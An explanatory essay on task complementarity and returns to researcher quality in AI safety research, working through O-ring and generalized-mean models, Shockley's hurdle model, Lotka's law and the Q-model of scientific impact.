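# Task complementarity and the returns to researcher quality in AI safety research

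## What the question is and why it has several parts

Alignment research, the largest part of technical AI safety, aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. It consists of many different tasks, and the people who do them differ in ability. The first question is whether the tasks depend on one another so strongly that a team does only as well as its weakest part. The second is whether an increase in a researcher's skill produces a more than proportionate increase in results. Anyone who hires for or funds a safety team assumes some answer to both.

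### Research tasks and research output

A research task is a piece of work within a project that one person could hand over to another. For example, a project to stop a language model from lying under pressure involves several tasks. Someone has to decide that this problem deserves the effort more than others do. Someone designs an experiment, writes the code and runs it on computers that other projects also need. Someone then interprets the result and checks that the fix works in new situations and has not damaged the model's other abilities. Finally, the company that trains the large models has to adopt the method for the work to have any effect. Researchers use "taste" to mean skill at choosing which problems and experiments are worth doing.

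Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describe much of this work as a slow loop of proposing a method, running it and checking it, with human researcher time as the bottleneck. Problems also arise in the handover from one task to the next. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) catalogues failures including ideas that weaken when implemented and retrieved evidence that the write-up misrepresents.

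*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, according to how easy they are to judge. Proving a theorem or coding an experiment is crisp because experts agree on whether it worked, while deciding what a paper's results imply is fuzzy because reasonable experts may differ. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment than in capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more capable. A capabilities team can train a model, score it and adjust. An alignment team cannot safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens, so it studies stand-ins, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then has to judge how much it can conclude from them.

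Output is hard to define. Studies of science mostly count papers or citations. Chen and colleagues instead measured the share of the gap between an untreated model's score and a perfect score that a method closes, which is closer to the purpose of the research. They combined three to five benchmarks for each problem with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on another therefore scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it one third. Bowkis and colleagues look at the output of a whole research programme, which they take to be an overall safety assessment. This is a calibrated estimate of the probability that the next AI system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective).

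How research output is measured partly determines the answer in advance. A count of papers adds up across researchers, however poor the worst researcher is. But a safety assessment with one wrong inference may be worse than no assessment, since it may persuade a company to release a dangerous system.

### Four claims that people run together

Two tasks, or two people, are complements when more of one raises the value of more of the other, and one can't easily make up for a shortage of the other. An experimental design and the code to run it are complements, because the design produces no results until somebody codes it. Substitutes can make up for each other. For example, if one of two people labelling data goes home early, the other can stay late.

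Discussions of research talent tend to mix up four separate claims:

- The tasks within a project are complements.
- A team's result follows its weakest member.
- A person's output rises more than in proportion to skill. This is what "superlinear returns to skill" means, and it makes sense only if someone measures skill separately from output.
- Many average researchers cannot replace one excellent one.

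A hypothetical laboratory shows that each of the four claims can hold while the other three fail. It employs a weak, an average and an excellent researcher, who score 1, 2 and 4 on a skill test. Their output depends on how the laboratory works, which differs across four versions of the example.

In one version, every finished experiment needs both a design and working code, and neither is of any use alone, so the tasks are complements in the strictest sense. The scores are working speeds, so in a month the three researchers finish one, two and four experiments. Even so, the three together finish seven, a researcher with twice the skill finishes twice as many, and two average researchers match the excellent one.

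Now suppose instead that the work is a single task, reading transcripts of a model's conversations for signs of deception, and that the three researchers read 100, 200 and 400 a day. The laboratory requires every team member to read every transcript before the team signs off, so the team clears only 100 a day, the pace of its slowest member. Reading doesn't depend on any other task here, and two average researchers working on separate piles still clear 400 a day between them.

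Or suppose the single task is finding flaws in safety tests, where each person works independently and output grows with the square of skill. The three researchers find 1, 4 and 16 flaws. Returns to skill are superlinear, but four average researchers find as many flaws as the excellent one, and the weakest member contributes only 1 of the team's 21.

The last version adapts an illustration from *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The laboratory has enough computers for only ten large experiments at a time, and a researcher picks which ones to run. Of the ten a weak researcher picks, one teaches the laboratory something. An average researcher picks two such experiments, and an excellent researcher picks four. All average researchers pick the same two, so hiring fifty of them still produces two insights. Each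 researcher's output is exactly proportional to skill, and the team does as well as its strongest member, since the others only rediscover what she would have found.

| The laboratory's work | Output alone (weak, average, excellent) | Output of all three as a team | Average researchers needed to match the excellent one | The one claim that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and code, both necessary | 1, 2, 4 | 7 | 2 | Tasks are complements |
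| Every member must read everything | 100, 200, 400 | 100 | 2, working apart | The team follows its weakest member |
| Output grows with the square of skill | 1, 4, 16 | 21 | 4 | Returns to skill are superlinear |
| Ten experiments, same good ideas | 1, 2, 4 | 4 | No number is enough | Many average researchers cannot replace an excellent one |

Real laboratories will rarely be this tidy, and the claims often occur together. One reason is that a popular family of economic models produces several of them at once. In these "weak-link" models, output is the product of the inputs, so it falls to zero when any one input is missing. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) credits their formalization to the economist Michael Kremer in 1993, and finds the same mechanism in a 1957 paper by William Shockley on research productivity. If research works like that, someone who is a fifth better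 at each of five tasks produces about two and a half times as much, so complementary tasks give superlinear returns. But this result depends on the inputs multiplying, and whether they do so in research is an empirical question.

### Why a heavy tail is not enough

In a heavy-tailed distribution, a small share of people account for a large share of the total. Scientific output is heavy-tailed. *Revisiting size effects in higher education research productivity* (2018) reports that among some 39,500 university faculty, 23% produced 77% of the measured scientific progress and about a quarter produced none. In *AI safety fieldbuilding*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours gives heavy-tailed talent as one reason to bring more people into AI safety, since top performers are considerably more productive than their peers.

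Returns to researcher quality may well be superlinear, but figures on how output varies can't establish this, because they don't show how output changes with skill. If skill had a heavy tail, proportional returns would produce the same distribution of output. So would several processes in which skill plays a small part.

Luck is one possible explanation for heavy-tailed success. *Talent vs Luck* (Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda, 2018) simulated 1,000 people over a forty-year working life. Talent followed a bell curve with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and everyone started with ten units of success. Equal numbers of lucky and unlucky events moved randomly among them. An unlucky event halved a person's success, and a lucky one doubled it with a probability equal to the person's talent. At the end, the 20 most successful people held 44% of all success. The most successful person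 had a talent of 0.61, barely above the mean, and finished with 2,560 units, while the most talented person, at 0.89, finished with less than one. This is a toy model, and its heavy tail comes from the assumption that events double or halve success. It shows that luck could produce the pattern, but falls far short of showing that it does.

There is evidence of accumulated advantage in real careers. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that in one funding competition, applicants just above the threshold later received more than twice as much funding as those just below it, even though applicants so close to a cut-off differ very little in quality. The winners had more resources for writing further applications, and some of the losers stopped competing. Resources also raise output directly. A professor with ten funded students will usually publish more than an equally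 able one with two, and the same goes for an AI researcher with a larger share of the computers.

A natural reply is that some people succeed repeatedly, which luck should not produce. Researchers usually test this with the Q-model, which treats the impact of each work as a random luck factor multiplied by a fixed personal factor, Q. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) reports that this model fits the careers of film-makers, musicians, authors and scientists well, and that a person's biggest hit is equally likely to be any of their works. In *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) decline to call Q talent, noting that the model's originators themselves said its mathematics would not change if Q reflected a person's education or institution.

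Ibrahim and Zaki then studied programmers who publish software packages, measuring each package's impact by how many other packages came to depend on it. They compared packages published close together in a career with packages published far apart, because a permanent personal advantage should keep even distant works alike, while momentum from a recent success should fade. In their main analysis, the permanent part accounted for about a fifth of the persistence in impact, and the rest behaved like momentum. The true share could be higher, because most packages had no measurable impact and including those zeros lowers the estimate. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) presents a more radical view. It estimates that scientists copy about 80% of citations from other papers' reference lists, and offers a model of random copying that could reproduce the repeated successes without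 including talent.

Pay is also a poor guide to differences in researcher quality. Epoch AI estimates that superstar researchers at leading AI companies earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues. It attributes much of the gap to the superstar effect: when one person's work reaches a billion users and extra staff cannot substitute for quality, a slight edge in ability is worth an enormous salary. A hundredfold gap in pay could therefore reflect a twofold gap in skill, or less. The essay's author also admits knowing of no good way to quantify researcher quality, and without one nobody can test directly for superlinear returns.

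### What depends on the answers

The first issue is hiring. In the invented laboratory where output grows with the square of skill, an excellent researcher produces as much as four average ones, so if she costs five times as much as one of them, the laboratory should hire the four. If all average researchers have the same good ideas, no saving on salaries makes up for not hiring her. If output is proportional to total skill, training many competent people does as much good as searching for a few brilliant ones, provided both yield the same total skill for the money.

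How a laboratory should form teams depends on the weakest-member claim, that a team's output is limited by its weakest member. Suppose a laboratory has two excellent readers, who each read 400 transcripts a day, and two weak ones, who each read 100. They work in pairs, and both members of a pair must read every transcript. Pairs of similar ability clear 500 transcripts a day in total, while mixed pairs clear 200. If the members of each pair could divide the transcripts instead, the four would clear 1,000 a day however they were paired. So the weakest-member claim is a reason to group people of similar ability, but superlinear returns alone are not.

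Another part of the question concerns AI systems that do some research tasks and not others. Say that designing an experiment and coding it take an average researcher a week each. A machine that codes instantly raises her output from two experiments a month to four, but no further, because each experiment still takes a week to design. If extra code could make up for missing design, her output would rise in step with the machine's coding speed. The question is pressing because current systems are so uneven. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), some staff at leading AI companies now delegate all their coding, yet GPT-6, OpenAI's newest generation of model, fails debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) summarizes developers' own test reports, in which models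 generally outperform people on optimization problems but are weak on complex debugging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that such tests leave out some real bottlenecks, such as ambiguous goals and the long wait to learn whether an improvement worked.

All of that evidence comes from AI capabilities research, and there is much less from alignment. The closest study is by Chen and colleagues, who had AI agents propose and test training methods against ten alignment failures. For seven of the ten, they also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. This comparison favors the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. More relevant here, agents that started from a human idea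 did no better than agents that chose their own direction, although both had read the same survey of published research. So where a good benchmark already exists, an experienced person's choice of method may no longer limit progress, though people still had to choose or build the benchmarks.

Most of the other measurements come from physicists, programmers, university faculty, economists and inventors. *Teams* (2021) reports complementarity between strong collaborators among economists and inventors. None of these fields closely matches alignment. Later experiments usually expose a wrong result in physics, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that an overconfident safety assessment could lead to the release of a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake. If they are right, a single bad judgement does more harm in alignment than in those other fields, and estimates from them would understate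 how much the weakest part matters. This argument is based on how the work is organised, and no one has yet measured the effect.

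## How complementary tasks let one weak step limit the result

How much the weakest part of a project matters depends on how the parts combine into a result. Economists often describe this combination with the generalized mean, a family of averages with one adjustable number, ρ (rho). At one extreme of ρ the result equals the best part, and at the other it equals the worst. Most real work presumably falls in between.

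### From the best part to the worst

Suppose a project has n tasks, and the team does them at qualities x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ. The generalized mean of the qualities is

M = ((x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + … + xₙ^ρ) / n)^(1/ρ)

The formula raises each quality to the power ρ, averages the results, and then raises that average to the power 1/ρ. When ρ is 1, M is the ordinary mean. When ρ is −1, the formula averages reciprocals, and the low qualities dominate because small numbers have large reciprocals. At ρ = 0 the formula would require dividing by zero, but as ρ approaches 0, M approaches the geometric mean, which for two tasks is the square root of the product of their qualities.

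The choice of average makes a big difference when the qualities are far apart. Here is the result for a project with one task at 2 and the other at 20, and what happens when the team doubles one of them:

| Average | ρ | σ | Tasks at 2 and 20 | Weak task doubled (4 and 20) | Strong task doubled (2 and 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | very large | not defined | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Ordinary mean | 1 | infinite | 11 | 12 | 21 |
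| Geometric mean | 0 | 1 | 6.3 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| Minimum | very negative | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Under the harmonic mean, doubling the score on the weak task raises the result by 83%, while doubling the score on the strong task raises it by only 5%. Under the ordinary mean, doubling the strong score helps more because it adds more points. The geometric mean is the dividing line, where doubling either score raises the result equally.

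The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how readily one input replaces another. For ρ below 1, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If one input becomes 1% more expensive relative to the other, a producer minimizing the cost of a given result will change the ratio in which she uses them by about σ percent. At σ = 0 she doesn't change the ratio, because she needs the inputs in fixed proportions.

When σ is below 1, the weak input sets a ceiling on the result. Under the harmonic mean, a project with one task at 2 stays below 4, however good the other task becomes. The harmonic mean also gives the overall speed of a project whose two halves go at different speeds, so this is the same ceiling that the researcher with the instant coding machine faced. The geometric mean has no ceiling, but a project with one task at 2 still needs the other at 200 to match a project with both at 20.

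Economists call tasks gross complements when σ is at or below 1, and *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), a theoretical paper on how data lets machines take over tasks, uses the same definition. In a weaker sense, two tasks are complements whenever improving one raises the value of improving the other. Every generalized mean with ρ below 1 has this property, even if σ is 3 or 4 and one task can largely stand in for the other. So showing that two research tasks are complements in the weaker sense does not show that either one is a bottleneck.

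### Kremer's O-ring model

The best-known weak-link model multiplies the qualities together instead of averaging them. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named it after the component that failed in the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of others. He defines a worker's quality at a task, q, as the expected share of the product's full value that survives the worker's doing it. A q of 0.95 could mean that she does the task perfectly 95% of the time and ruins the product otherwise, or that she always costs the product 5% of its value. Leaving equipment aside, a team with one worker on each of n tasks produces

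Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × nB

where B is the output per worker if everybody works perfectly. Kremer assumes that mistakes are independent of each other, and that quantity cannot replace quality within a project, so that two mediocre chefs don't add up to a good one. He does let a firm run as many copies of the project as it likes.

In an O-ring model, output is the product of the task qualities, so small shortfalls across many tasks compound quickly. A team that does ten tasks at 0.90 each produces 0.35 of the full value. At 0.95 it produces 0.60, and at 0.99 it produces 0.90. If nine tasks are at 0.99 and one is at 0.50, the team produces 0.46, about half of what it would produce with all ten at 0.99. It still outperforms the team that does everything at 0.90, although its weakest task is far worse. The weakest task alone would determine output only if output were the minimum of the task qualities.

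Weak work on some tasks also lowers the value of good work on the others. Kremer considers an economy in which everyone's quality halves at two tasks, say machine maintenance and accounting. Output falls by 75%, and so does the gain from doing any other task better. People doing those other tasks then have less reason to improve, which lowers output further.

The model's main prediction is that people of similar skill end up working together. Suppose a project has two tasks, and two workers have a q of 0.9 and two have a q of 0.5. A firm that already has a 0.9 worker on one task gains 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 of a project's value by hiring the other 0.9 worker instead of a 0.5 worker. A firm that has a 0.5 worker gains only 0.20 from the same choice, so it is outbid. The matched pairs produce 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06, whereas two mixed pairs would produce 2 × 0.45 = 0.90. This argument requires tasks to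 be complements only in the weak sense, so finding strong researchers clustered in a few laboratories would not show that σ is below 1.

Matching then makes pay rise steeply with skill. When everyone on a team has the same skill, the team's output is q^n × nB, so each of its n members earns q^n × B. With ten tasks, someone with a q of 0.99 is about 4% more skilled than someone with a q of 0.95 but earns 51% more. Equipment widens this gap. More skilled workers waste less of the money spent renting equipment, so firms give them more of it, and pay becomes proportional to q^(n/(1 − α)), where α is the share of output that goes to the equipment's owners. If α is one third, the 51% premium becomes 86%.

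These results assume that firms can see how skilled people are. Kremer also considers firms that see only a noisy test score. Because each score is partly luck, these firms adjust their estimates of skill towards the average. Pay then rises with the score to the power of n (the number of tasks) times the share of the variation in scores that comes from real skill. If half the variation is noise, pay in a ten-task job rises with the fifth power of the score instead of the tenth. The reduction could be large in research, where nobody has a good measure of quality.

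Kremer supports the model with ten broad facts about economies, such as that secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks. He concedes that each could have other causes. He also notes that academics often work alongside people of similar skill, but suggests this may be because good colleagues teach each other more, which would produce the same clustering even without complementarity. In the podcast *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages* (2026), the economists Benzell and Fradkin reread the paper. They began 70% and 60% confident, respectively, that close complementarity is the most important reason high earners cluster within firms, and became slightly more confident after discussing it. One of Fradkin's doubts is that the best basketball players spread out across teams instead of gathering in one.

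### When one person's returns become superlinear

When qualities multiply, a team's output is proportional to each member's quality, so a slightly better researcher is not necessarily worth far more to her team. Suppose nine members of a ten-task team each have a quality, q, of 0.95. If the tenth has a q of 0.90, the team keeps 0.567 of the full value, and if she has a q of 0.99, it keeps 0.624. She is 10% better and the team produces 10% more, because the other nine qualities multiply to a constant. Better colleagues raise that constant and make each point of her skill worth more, but with the same colleagues, each additional point adds the same amount.

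A generalized mean with ρ below 1 gives even smaller returns to improving one researcher. For example, if the harmonic mean combines two researchers' qualities and one stays at 2, raising the other from 2 to 4 to 8 raises the result from 2 to 2.67 to 3.2. The second increase in quality is twice as large as the first but adds less to the result, because by then the colleague is the bottleneck. Tasks that are strict complements therefore give diminishing returns to improving one person on one task.

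Pay rises steeply with skill in Kremer's model because more skilled workers also have more skilled colleagues. The worker with a q of 0.99 earns 51% more than the one with 0.95 because she works with nine others who also have 0.99. If she replaced one member of the weaker team, its output would rise by only 4%. A plot of researchers' output against their ability across laboratories could therefore rise steeply even if each person's contribution, given her team, is exactly proportional to her skill.

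A researcher's returns can be superlinear if her skill enters several tasks. If she does four of the ten tasks, her skill, q, appears in the product four times, and a 10% improvement in it raises output by 46%. William Shockley's 1957 account of research productivity describes the case where one person supplies every ability in the product. The researcher's value therefore depends on how the laboratory divides its work. If specialists take over three of her four tasks, output becomes proportional to her skill rather than to its fourth power.

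In all of these cases, output can be written as the generalized mean M raised to a power r, so a 1% rise in everyone's skill raises output by about r percent. A 1% rise in one person's skill raises output by about r × s percent, where s is the share of the sum x₁^ρ + … + xₙ^ρ that comes from her tasks. Her returns are superlinear when r × s is greater than 1.

A product of ten qualities is their geometric mean raised to the tenth power, so r is 10. Someone who does one of the ten tasks has a share s of one tenth, so r × s is 1. For someone who does four tasks, it is 4. If skilled people work together, so that a better worker comes with nine equally better colleagues, the comparison covers all ten tasks and r × s is 10. If output is an average that isn't raised to a power, r is 1. Since s can't exceed 1, nobody's returns are then more than proportional, however complementary the tasks are.

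Complementarity affects returns through s, because ρ determines how much each person's improvement counts. With the harmonic mean and qualities of 2 and 20, the weak person's share is 0.91 and the strong person's is 0.09. If r is 2, the weak person has superlinear returns (1.8) and the strong person has almost none (0.18). People who cite weak links as a reason to pay for stars usually have nearly the opposite in mind. The case for stars requires a high r, together with either broad jobs or matched teams.

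Complementarity between tasks does not determine how large r is. Kremer points out that his matching result still holds when r is below 1, but differences in skill then lead to smaller, not larger, differences in output and pay. He calls the choice between increasing and decreasing returns an empirical question, which "presumably has different answers in different industries". For research, the answer depends partly on what the laboratory wants. If any flaw makes a result worthless, multiplying the qualities makes sense. If the laboratory wants many results and can tolerate some bad ones, a team with qualities of 0.90 could match a team with qualities of 0.99 by doing about 2.6 times as many projects.

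### Ways around a weak step

The calculations so far treat the weak step as fixed, but people who know that a step is weak can usually do something about it, most simply by repeating it. In the team with nine tasks at 0.99 and one at 0.50, suppose the weak task either works or fails outright, and the team can tell when it has failed. Allowing up to three attempts raises the chance of success on that task from 0.50 to 0.875, and on the whole project from 0.46 to 0.80. The team spends more time on the weak task, making 1.75 attempts on average instead of one.

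Repeating a failed task helps only if somebody recognizes the failure. Suppose half of all attempts succeed, and a checker passes all good work, catches 80% of failures, and sends those back until something passes. About 83% of the work that gets through is good, and more attempts cannot raise that figure because each one faces the same imperfect check. Repetition therefore works better for the crisp tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe, such as writing code that runs, than for the fuzzy ones on which experts disagree. A second check of everything that passed would raise the figure to about 96%, but only if the checker misses failures at random. A checker who shares the author's blind spots will do worse on the mistakes the author didn't notice.

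*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models an AI-assisted job as a fixed sequence of steps, all of which are required, so σ between steps is zero. A worker can do a step by hand, or she can ask an AI system to do it, check the output and ask again until it is right. If a check takes t minutes and the AI succeeds with probability q, the step takes her t/q minutes on average. She can also let the AI run several steps in a row and check only the final output. Such a chain succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the steps' chances, as in Kremer's model, but each attempt needs only one check.

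One of their examples has three steps, which take 25, 6 and 8 units of time by hand. The AI succeeds at them with probability 0.95, 0.30 and 0.90, and checking its work takes 25, 3.5 and 4 units. If the worker considers each step separately, she should do the first two herself and leave the third to the AI, for an expected total of 35.4 units. If the AI runs all three as a chain, it succeeds about one time in four, but each attempt takes her only the 4 units of the final check, so the expected total is 15.6. The AI then does the second step even though it fails at it 70% of the time and she is better at it. Doing that step by hand would break the chain and lose the large saving on the first step.

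The saving depends on the final check. Demirer and colleagues assume that it catches a mistake anywhere in the chain and takes no longer than checking the last step alone. They mention that the mechanism would still work if each added step made the check modestly longer. But if checking the whole chain took 9 units instead of 4, the total would be 35.1 and the chain would save almost nothing. If the check missed mistakes, the chain would be quick but its result would be unreliable. I expect both problems in research, where an error in the second step may not show in the finished write-up.

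The order of the steps matters too. In another of their examples, the AI is fairly good at two steps of a job and poor at the other two. If good and poor steps alternate, the best plan uses no AI and takes 28 units of time. If the two good steps are adjacent, the AI can run them as a chain, and the time falls to about 24 units. For the same reason, improving an AI system may save little time until it is reliable enough to make a longer chain worthwhile, at which point the savings jump.

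Using data on business processes and occupations, Demirer and colleagues found that, as expected, a given step is more likely to go to AI in workflows where the neighboring steps do too. Practitioners had supplied the order of steps in the business processes, but Demirer and colleagues had to ask a language model for the order of tasks in the occupations. Neither dataset is specifically about research.

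When a second person on the same task acts as a backup, it can be better to pair strong workers with weak ones. Suppose two people look for a fatal flaw in an experiment, and only one of them needs to find it. With the four workers from before, the matched pairs succeed with probability 0.99 and 0.75, while the mixed pairs each succeed with probability 0.95. Mixed pairs therefore give 1.90 expected successes, compared with 1.74 for matched pairs. Kremer gives the example of a pilot with a backup, where the best arrangement puts the most skilled with the least skilled. So a laboratory might group its strongest people to run a project and then spread them out to review everyone else's.

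A team can sometimes put its weaker member where mistakes waste less work. Kremer gives the example of Rembrandt's workshop, where assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands if their work was acceptable. Suppose an assistant succeeds 60% of the time and the master 90%. If the assistant goes first on 100 canvases, the master works on the 60 good ones and finishes 54. If the master goes first, he works on all 100 and the assistant on 90 to finish the same 54. The order matters only if spoiled canvases are noticed before the second person starts. Otherwise both people work on all 100. The example therefore gives little reason to leave the choice of research question to the least experienced person, since a poor question is often noticed only after the experiments.

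Another remedy is to move effort to the weak step. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply, some of which machines can take over. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay on their model, explains that the quality of each task is proportional to the hours she spends on it. Suppose she has ten tasks and ten hours, and a machine takes over five of the tasks. She now has two hours for each of the other five instead of one, which doubles the quality of each. If the machine does its tasks as well as she did, output rises by a factor of 2⁵, or 32. Output falls below its original level only if the machine does its five tasks less than half as well as she did. Gans and Goldfarb call this reallocation of time the focus mechanism.

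Automating one task therefore changes the return to automating the others. When the machine does eight of the ten tasks, the worker has five hours for each of the remaining two and does them five times as well as she used to. Automating one of those two would raise output only if the machine did it at least two and a half times as well as she originally did. Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may automate several tasks at once even when machines improve smoothly. A worker's income can rise under partial automation, they find, because the tasks left to her become more valuable. They conclude that indices that add up the share of a job's tasks AI can do will overstate how many people it displaces.

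The size of the focus effect depends on the assumption that quality keeps rising in proportion to hours. Someone who proofreads a paper for ten hours instead of one will not find ten times as many errors, and if quality levels off, so does the benefit of extra time. Benzell raises a related objection on the podcast, that if height stopped mattering in basketball, tall players could not turn their height into agility. People can move their hours between tasks more easily than their talents, so a programmer with no research taste may gain little from an AI system that frees her to spend all day choosing experiments.

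In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation in which tasks are complements, the bottleneck at tasks that machines can't do is weaker when people move to those tasks faster. The model assumes by default that they move at once, which is optimistic for skills that take years to learn.

Adding people to a weak step can make it more likely that someone makes a mistake. In *The O-ring theory of the firm*, Rauh (2018) models a firm that divides its tasks equally among its workers. With more workers, each has a narrower job and makes fewer mistakes, but there are more people who can make one. In one example that fits Rauh's formula, a worker who does the whole job succeeds a third of the time. If two people split it, each succeeds 41% of the time, but both succeed only 17% of the time. Specialists also produce more when nothing goes wrong, so dividing the work can still be worthwhile. The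 benefit is smaller in work where a mistake at any handover ruins the whole result.

Finally, a team can drop the weak step or choose a project that doesn't need it. In an O-ring project, a step of quality 0.50 is worth including only if it at least doubles the value of the finished product, whereas a step of quality 0.99 has to add only about 1%. Kremer shows that skilled teams therefore choose more complicated projects than unskilled ones, which makes the gap between them wider than it would be if both did the same project. Over a longer period, other people may find a different route. Benzell notes that the space shuttle's weak link mattered a great deal when the shuttle was the only way into space, and that there are now two or three ways, each with its own weak link. Both economists think O-ring logic fits an individual worker best and a whole economy worst, because there are more ways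 to reorganize work at larger scales and over longer times. A research field probably lies between the two, since a laboratory stuck on one approach can switch to another, but only if someone has developed the alternative.

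## Whether a researcher's output rises faster than skill

If a project's output is the product of how well each step is done, the output of someone who does many of the steps rises faster than her skill. William Shockley proposed this in 1957 to explain why some people in research laboratories publish so much more than others. Measuring this inequality is much easier than establishing its cause.

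### How unequal research output is

Lotka (1926), in *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity*, counted the entries for each author whose surname began with A or B in an index of chemistry papers from 1907 to 1916. Of the 6,891 authors, 58% had one entry and 15% had two. The number of authors with n entries was roughly 1/n² of the number with one, a pattern that later writers call Lotka's law. The 7% of authors with ten or more entries account for 46% of the total of about 22,900, and the 58% with one entry account for 17%. Lotka found nearly the same pattern in a history of physics that listed only outstanding contributions, where 59% of the 1,325 names appeared once.

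These counts omit people who published nothing. Lotka credited joint papers to the senior author, and he remarked that the most prolific chemist, with 346 entries, had not worked alone. He also fitted his law only to authors with up to 30 entries in chemistry and 17 in physics. Bensman and Smolinsky (2017), in *Lotka's inverse square law of scientific productivity*, criticize this as an extreme truncation of the data. Lotka was cautious about causes, and wrote that the form of such a distribution "throws little or no light on the underlying physical relations".

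Shockley's *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957) found that some people published at least fifty times as fast as others. He contrasted this with simpler acts, such as running a mile or speaking quickly, where people differ far less. According to *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, an ecologist's essay on the paper, Shockley found that papers and patents both followed a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. Lotka's law is a power law, but the two distributions are hard to tell apart in practice. *Leaky Pipelines*, an essay on multi-step processes, notes that people who fit power laws do not always compare them carefully with lognormals.

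### Shockley's product of abilities

Shockley's main explanation is that a researcher must clear eight hurdles to publish a paper. She has to think of a good problem, work on it, recognize a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write it up, write adequately, make good use of criticism, submit the paper to a journal, and persist in making the changes the journal wants. Her publication rate is proportional to the product of her probabilities of clearing each hurdle. Somebody who is 50% more likely than average to clear each one would therefore publish 1.5⁸, or about 25.6, times as much.

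The multiplication also explains the lognormal shape. The logarithm of output is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve as long as none of them dominates.

Suppose that each person's rating on each of the eight abilities is equally likely to be 1.5 or two thirds. Someone with four high ratings and four low ones has an output of 1. One person in 256 has eight high ratings and an output of 25.6, and one in 256 has eight low ratings and an output of 0.04. People with at least seven high ratings are 3.5% of the population and produce 24% of the total output, although none of them is extraordinary at any single ability.

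The physicist Zener (1968) reworked Shockley's data with a similar theory. His formulas are equivalent to multiplying several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With three factors, the top tenth of people produce 38% of the output, and with eight they produce 71%. Zener (1970) used Lotka's counts to estimate how many factors there are. The estimate depends on the assumed spread of each factor, so a few abilities that vary widely could produce the same inequality as many that vary a little.

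How common a 25-fold advantage would be depends on how strongly the eight abilities are correlated. If they are independent, only one person in 256 is above the median on all eight, and far fewer are 50% better than the median on all of them. But people who are good at recognizing results are probably also better than average at choosing problems. If each ability has a standard deviation of about 20%, someone one standard deviation above the median in output produces 1.8 times the median when the abilities are independent, and about five times when they are perfectly correlated. A general ability that helps at every step would therefore make returns to skill much steeper.

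The figure of 25 also depends on which hurdles count. Two of Shockley's eight concern getting a paper into a journal. If a company's safety team only needs findings that colleagues will use, six hurdles remain and the advantage falls to 11-fold. Another laboratory might add hurdles, such as getting a share of the computers. Commenters on the ecologist's essay pointed out that a researcher who writes badly can remove that hurdle by working with a good writer.

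Shockley inferred the eight abilities rather than measuring them. He offered another explanation of the same distribution, based on how associations between ideas multiply in the mind. Both explanations would produce a lognormal, so the publication data can't distinguish between them. The data also can't show that the abilities are inborn. According to the ecologist's essay, the paper contains the roots of the eugenic views that Shockley later promoted, but the hurdle model doesn't require those views, since people can learn to write or to take criticism.

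He advised managers to hire the most productive researchers, who might cost 50% to 100% more than average ones and produce at least ten times as much. This assumes that a manager can identify such people in advance and that they would publish as much in a different laboratory.

### The Q-model

Counting papers gives a minor paper and a breakthrough equal weight. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, instead counted the citations each paper received in the ten years after publication. Their main sample was 2,887 physicists whose publications spanned at least 20 years, with at least ten papers in total and at least one every five years.

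A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be any paper in the sequence of their work, as with film-makers and musicians. Shuffling the order of each physicist's papers made no detectable difference to this pattern. Physicists do tend to publish their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers, but that is because they publish more papers then.

Sinatra and colleagues tested whether success is pure luck, as its random timing might suggest. In their model, every paper draws its citations from the same distribution, so physicists differ only in how many papers they write. The model reproduced the random timing, but it did not reproduce the fact that the most highly cited papers came from people whose other papers also did well.

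They therefore proposed the Q-model, in which a paper's impact is Q × p, where Q is a fixed personal factor and p is luck. For someone with many papers, a simple estimate of Q is the geometric mean of her citation counts divided by about 2.5, which removes the average contribution of luck. Somebody with papers cited 5, 20 and 80 times has a geometric mean of 20 and a Q of about 8. Three papers are too few, though, because a single hit would change the estimate a lot. With thirty papers, multiplying one paper's citations by ten raises the estimate by only 8%.

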